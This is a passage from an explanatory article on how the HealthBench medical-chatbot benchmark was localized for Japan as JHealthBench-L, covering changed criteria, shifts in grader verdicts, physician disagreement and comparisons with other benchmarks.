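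LLM-jp-3.1, a model developed in Japan, did far worse, with an overall score of −0.062. It scored lowest on completeness, at −0.223. When asked about painkillers for someone with sickle cell anemia, it named two suitable drugs but left out doses and the warning signs of an emergency. These omissions could matter to a patient in any country, so it would be wrong to blame the whole result on foreign criteria.

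### What the 39.1% counts

Hisada and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which parts of HealthBench would work in Japan:

| | Scenarios | Rubric entries |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Applicable with adjustments | 716 | 2,855 |
| Inapplicable | 133 | 189 |

They conclude that over 60% of the criteria need changes. But the rubric entries add up to exactly 5,000, and HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, so Gemini seems to have classified each conversation's whole set of criteria at once. (The scenarios add up to only 4,955.)

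A whole set of criteria needs adjusting if even one of them doesn't suit Japan. A typical conversation has 11 criteria. If each had an independent 92% chance of suiting Japan as written, only 40% of sets (0.92¹¹) would need no changes. The 39.1% is therefore compatible with most individual criteria being usable in Japan.

No clinician checked the classification, and at least one example is doubtful. Gemini classified a criterion as inapplicable because the criterion accepts short-term use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, without a dermatologist's supervision, while Japan requires a prescription for the drug. The United States requires one too, so the problem may be the criterion itself rather than a difference between countries.

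*JHealthBench-L*, a later study by Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), compared such classifications with a physician's. GPT-5.5 sorted rubrics into those usable as translated, those needing minor edits and those needing major edits, and agreed with the physician on only 33 of 79. Two physicians agreed with each other on 43 of 80, so one physician's judgment would not have settled the matter either.

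### Adapting 79 consultations

JHealthBench-L is a version of part of HealthBench for Japanese patients, with 79 consultations and 1,022 criteria. The team, from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology and the health technology company Ubie, made it as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 translated HealthBench into Japanese. The team selected 300 candidate conversations with patients or other laypeople.
2. GPT-5.5 drafted a localized version of each, searching the web and citing Japanese sources. It could not add or delete criteria or change their points.
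3. A specialist physician went through each of 80 cases, choosing for every criterion whether to use the plain translation, use the draft, rewrite it or delete it. Specialists could also add criteria and change points.
4. Two other physicians reviewed each case without knowing where the wording came from. They also graded one model's reply to it.
5. A group that included physicians settled the disagreements. It dropped one case, which asked for a translation from English to French.

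The specialists used GPT-5.5's draft for 80.7% of the criteria and the plain translation for 14.5%, and rewrote 4.4%. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the resulting criteria. These figures suggest that the drafts were good, but the plan allowed a specialist 30 minutes for each conversation and its roughly 13 criteria, and someone working that quickly might accept a merely adequate draft.

### When replacing a drug's name is not enough

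Some criteria need new logic when they are adapted for Japan. Hisada and colleagues briefed the physicians with an example that they left out of the benchmark, an Italian conversation about a cough syrup. One criterion penalized a false statement about the syrup. If a translator had replaced only the syrup's name with that of a Japanese syrup, the criterion would have penalized a true statement, because the two products have different ingredients.

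In an invented version of the problem, Syrup A, sold in Italy, contains no sedative, but Syrup B, sold in Japan, does. A chatbot correctly tells a Japanese user that Syrup B contains a sedative.

| Criterion, worth −8 points | Effect on the correct reply |
|---|---|
| Says that Syrup A contains a sedative | None, but it no longer tests anything relevant |
| Says that Syrup B contains a sedative | Loses 8 points |
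| Gives wrong information about the ingredients of Syrup B | None |

The second criterion is fluent and names a Japanese product, so a reader who doesn't know the product could easily miss the mistake. The reviewers found five criteria in JHealthBench-L that still contained foreign assumptions, and all five looked localized at first glance. One named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

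### The same replies under two rubrics

Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on both the plain translation and the localized version, with three replies per conversation. The average score was 0.424 on the translation and 0.451 on the localized version.

The order of the models changed little, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817. Tau is the number of pairs of models that kept their order minus the number that reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. The 18 models form 153 pairs, so if there were no ties, 139 pairs kept their order and 14 reversed, which gives (139 − 14) / 153 = 0.817. The top two and bottom three models kept their places. The middle of the ranking changed more, with Qwen3-32B falling from 9th to 14th.

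The verdicts on individual criteria changed more. In 44 of the 79 cases, the team had not altered the conversation, so it could grade the same replies with both rubrics. A model grader doesn't always give the same verdict twice, so 7.3% of verdicts flipped even on criteria that were identical in both versions. On modified criteria, 17.7% flipped.

| Criteria | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.3% |
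| Translated differently, with the same content | 10.7% |
| All with modified wording | 17.7% |
| Adapted to Japan | 25.5% |
| Changed during the final review | 28.3% |

If the grader's own noise is the same on both kinds of criteria, about 10 percentage points of the 17.7% come from the changes in the rubric. Rewording alone had only a small effect and adapting the content had a larger one, which supports this. But a flip doesn't show which verdict was right, and the team checked the grader against physicians only on the localized rubric, so some of the flips may be the grader's mistakes.

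The clearest errors come from a conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese. One criterion, worth 9 points, required a Brazilian emergency number, and none of the 54 Japanese replies met it. When the criterion was changed to require Japan's number, 119, 48 replies met it. The other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department but didn't mention 119. One reply by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the localized one, although only 4 of the 25 verdicts changed.

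The team chose this case as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Cases about whether a patient needs urgent care had almost the same average score under both rubrics. The largest gains were in managing chronic diseases (0.041) and in prevention and general health information (0.051), where Japanese guidelines and public programs matter more.

### How a stable ranking can hide wrong verdicts

If a wrong criterion penalizes every model equally, it lowers all their scores but doesn't change their ranking. Suppose three chatbots answer the question about the father's chest pain, and all say to call 119. They earn 12, 8 and 4 points on the rest of the invented rubric.

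| Chatbot | Score with Brazil's number | Score with Japan's number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 / 24 = 0.50 | 21 / 24 = 0.88 |
| B | 8 / 24 = 0.33 | 17 / 24 = 0.71 |
| C | 4 / 24 = 0.17 | 13 / 24 = 0.54 |

The first rubric is wrong about the most important piece of advice in all three replies, but it still ranks the chatbots correctly. In measurement invariance terms, this is an intercept shift, like GPT-4's inflated scores for every answer in Odia.

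Errors can also cancel out in a model's average score, because some replies gain points when a criterion changes and others lose them. In the 44 cases with unaltered conversations, the average rose by only 0.018, which is too small to distinguish reliably from no change.

Two rubrics can rank models similarly but differ in how far apart they score them. With the translated rubric, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.556 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.338, a gap of 0.22. With the localized rubric, Claude's score rose and Qwen's fell slightly, widening the gap to 0.31. Commercial models made most of the gains, probably because they know more about Japanese health care and the translated rubric gave them little credit for it.

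A translated rubric would therefore probably work for ranking models roughly, but not for deciding whether a chatbot's advice is good enough for patients. Training would be the worst use, because developers increasingly reward models for meeting rubric criteria. A model trained on the translated chest-pain rubric would get 9 points for giving a Japanese user the wrong country's emergency number and none for telling them to call 119.

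### Mistakes in the original criteria

About a third of the 67 items that reviewers flagged had problems that were already in HealthBench, so part of the difference between the two rubrics is unrelated to Japan. In one conversation, a breastfeeding woman who takes an antidepressant feels groggy. One criterion deducts 10 points for suggesting that she change when or how she takes her doses without first consulting her psychiatrist, but another awards 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose. The contradiction probably arose from combining several physicians' criteria into one rubric. The Japanese team changed the +7 to −10.

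In another case, a criterion deducted 8 points for explaining what to do when the ambulance arrives. This is good advice, so the team changed the score to +8. In eight of the 79 cases, one criterion was simply that the response contain no factually incorrect information, which one reviewer thought was impossible to judge.

These faults affect English speakers too, so a low score on the original HealthBench isn't always deserved. Repairing them also makes it harder to measure the effect of localization. Hisada and colleagues had two language models sort the changes by reason, and counted a change as specific to Japan only if the models agreed in all four runs. On the negative-point criteria in this group, replies were penalized 7.1 percentage points less often under the localized rubric. This is better evidence than the overall score difference that moving the rubric between countries has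 an effect.

### Institutions, medical facts and ways of explaining

The changes for Japan were of several kinds:

| What changed | Original | Japanese version |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | An insurer's list of approved providers | Screening through a city, employer or health insurer |
| Medical guidance | American Heart Association blood-pressure stages | Japanese Society of Hypertension stages |
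| Language and style | "Unnatural in Portuguese" | "Unnatural in Japanese" |

Changes to the institutions a rubric mentions are the easiest to justify, since patients can't use a service that doesn't exist where they live. Changes to medical facts need more care, because guidelines differ between countries, as they do for osteoporosis, but the biology is the same. A localized rubric can therefore keep the explanation of why high blood pressure is dangerous and change the reading at which a patient should see a doctor.

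Criteria like the one about Portuguese may be one reason for the large drops in the 2025 study. If a grader has to decide whether a Japanese reply sounds unnatural in Portuguese, its verdict is a poor measure of the reply's quality.

Very few of the changes concerned how to explain something. Here are the criteria in each axis that the language models unanimously classed as adapted to Japan:

| Axis | Criteria | Adapted to Japan | Share |
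|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 442 | 173 | 39% |
| Accuracy | 301 | 109 | 36% |
| Context awareness | 162 | 42 | 26% |
| Communication quality | 75 | 8 | 11% |
| Instruction following | 41 | 3 | 7% |

One interpretation is that communication criteria transfer well because good communication is much the same in Japan as elsewhere. The criterion "Uses overly technical terms", for example, needs little adaptation. But the method also made differences in style hard to find, because the specialists started from HealthBench's criteria and a draft that kept the purpose of those criteria. Nobody asked Japanese patients to compare two explanations, or asked physicians, before showing them the rubric, to write down what makes an explanation good.

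*Beyond the Rubric* did find differences between the style HealthBench called for and the style that suited the chatbot's users. When a user asked whether it was normal for her period to be two weeks late, the Mumbai chatbot suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance". The HealthBench criterion called for explicitly recommending a test if she was sexually active. The researchers preferred the chatbot's wording because of taboos about premarital sex in India. They also report that the women the chatbot serves prefer short replies with clear next steps, while HealthBench often calls for long ones. This is informal evidence from the chatbot's developers and their partners, but it concerns explanation more directly than most of the Japanese results.

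The localized Japanese rubric still seems to reward long replies, as HealthBench does. The thinking version of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, wrote replies with a median of 4,434 characters and scored 0.428. Its successor's replies had a median of 1,060 characters and scored 0.285. Most of the drop was in completeness, while the communication score was slightly but not significantly higher. The shorter replies may well have left out things patients need to know. But some patients might understand and remember them better, and a rubric built on physicians' judgments can't measure whether they would.

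### What 79 cases and eight physicians can establish

About a third of the criteria in JHealthBench-L needed adapting to Japan, but that share can't be applied to HealthBench as a whole because the team deliberately sampled cases that seemed to need changes. Of the 300 candidates, GPT-5.5 had judged 30 usable as translated, 150 in need of minor edits and 120 in need of major ones. The team also left out conversations with clinicians, and most of the final cases came from a few specialties.

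The study also covers only one country. Japan has universal health insurance, national guidelines and an ambulance service that anyone can call, so there was usually a local equivalent to put in the criterion. In a place with no ambulances, replacing the emergency number would not help, and a physician would have to decide what good advice about chest pain is.

The physicians also often disagreed. When two of them graded the same reply, they agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, for a kappa of 0.51. Roughly half of the verdicts were "met", so an imbalance between verdicts doesn't explain the low kappa. Two physicians applying the same criterion disagreed 24.4% of the time, while the grader's verdict changed between the two versions of a modified criterion only 17.7% of the time. This comparison understates the importance of localization, because physicians' disagreements partly cancel out over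 many verdicts, while an error such as a wrong ambulance number is repeated every time.

The disagreement isn't limited to Japan. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by HealthBench's own physicians, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria explained less than 7% of the variation in disagreement, so better criteria would probably not remove much of it. Physicians were more likely to disagree when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Stating where the patient lives would supply some of the missing context, but ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so most disagreements would remain.

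When physicians disagree this much, scores also depend on who grades the replies. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested two models on 30 HealthBench items in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.62 in Japanese and 0.44 in English, but GPT-5.5 graded the English replies, while two human experts graded those in each of the other languages. In JHealthBench-L, all nine model graders tested were stricter than the physicians' agreed verdicts. The English score may therefore be lower only because a model graded the replies.

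### Writing a medical rubric from scratch

Physicians can also write a new rubric for their own country instead of adapting one from elsewhere. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. It involved 141 physicians, and each case took 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 to review. JHealthBench-L planned on about one physician-hour to localize each case. Its cases had fewer than half as many criteria, but even allowing for that, localization needed far less time.

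JHealthBench-L's physicians could change a criterion about insurance, but they mostly worked within HealthBench's definition of a good reply. Writing a rubric from scratch takes more resources, but it lets physicians choose what to measure and replace that definition if they disagree with it.

A locally written rubric may still not reflect what local experts do. Zheng and colleagues asked Chinese physicians to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. The answers met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 AI models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria on the full benchmark, although a model graded their answers. The physicians may have scored low because busy doctors write less than they should. Or the criteria may reward a thoroughness that neither doctors nor patients expect from a written answer, which would be the same problem as HealthBench's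 long replies.

Ota, Saigusa and colleagues worked with physicians to build a Japanese medical test, described in *医療系対話AIにおける評価基準の策定と自動評価手法の比較検証*, because they considered translated foreign benchmarks insufficient. Grading item by item gave more consistent results on individual answers, but a simple overall rating was better for telling models apart.

The Chinese physicians also worked from a list of 73 general criteria, one of which is that the reply addresses the user's main question directly in its opening sentences or first few paragraphs. They apparently consider this criterion reasonable, at least for medical advice, although the studies of pupils' stories and students' essays might suggest that it would be foreign to East Asia. However, the list drew partly on existing ways of evaluating medical AI, so the criterion may have come from an English-language rubric.
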